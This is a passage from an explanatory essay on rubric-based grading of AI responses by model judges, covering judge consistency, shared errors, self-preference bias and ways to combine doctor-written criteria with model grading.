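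The experiments with swapped responses show that models can be consistent after training. Clear criteria also help: Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics improved judges of every size, with the largest gains for the smallest ones. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the three reference models agreed with human graders on individual medical and science criteria about as well as human graders agree with one another. This is good evidence that models can check specific requirements, but it is less informative about whether they judge poems as people do.

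Written criteria and reasons also make mistakes easier to find. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause because the judges had explained each decision. A single score from an ordinary reward model would have shown only that something was wrong. But an explanation can be misleading, since training often rewards only the verdict.

Shared errors are the strongest argument against relying on model judges. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the two made each type of mistake in nearly identical proportions. Adding a second judge would therefore help less than its accuracy suggests, as with ensembles of reward models.

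A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. Mahmoud and colleagues reduced this risk by using reference models from three companies. The *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments were more exposed to it because GPT-4o-mini judged responses during training and again in the main evaluation. Some of the reported gain could reflect that model's particular errors. A developer could measure the bias directly by having people and several models judge the same responses, then checking whether each model overrates responses from its own family.

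### Combining human and model grading

In their published work, AI laboratories increasingly divide the job between people and models. In HealthBench, doctors write the criteria and a model applies them. Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that experts can also contribute by writing reference answers, which a model turns into criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues use an inexpensive judge for training, stronger ones for evaluation, and human grades to check the stronger judges.

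When part of a task has a checkable answer, developers can add a program to check it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone. Rubrics can also penalise bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, which a program that checks only the answer would accept.

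For questions like the headache one, a doctor could write a rubric of essential criteria and pitfalls, and a model could apply it to thousands of responses. The doctor should then read a sample of the responses with the highest rewards, without looking at the rubric first. If an answer meets every criterion and still seems bad, the next version of the rubric has to cover what is wrong with it.
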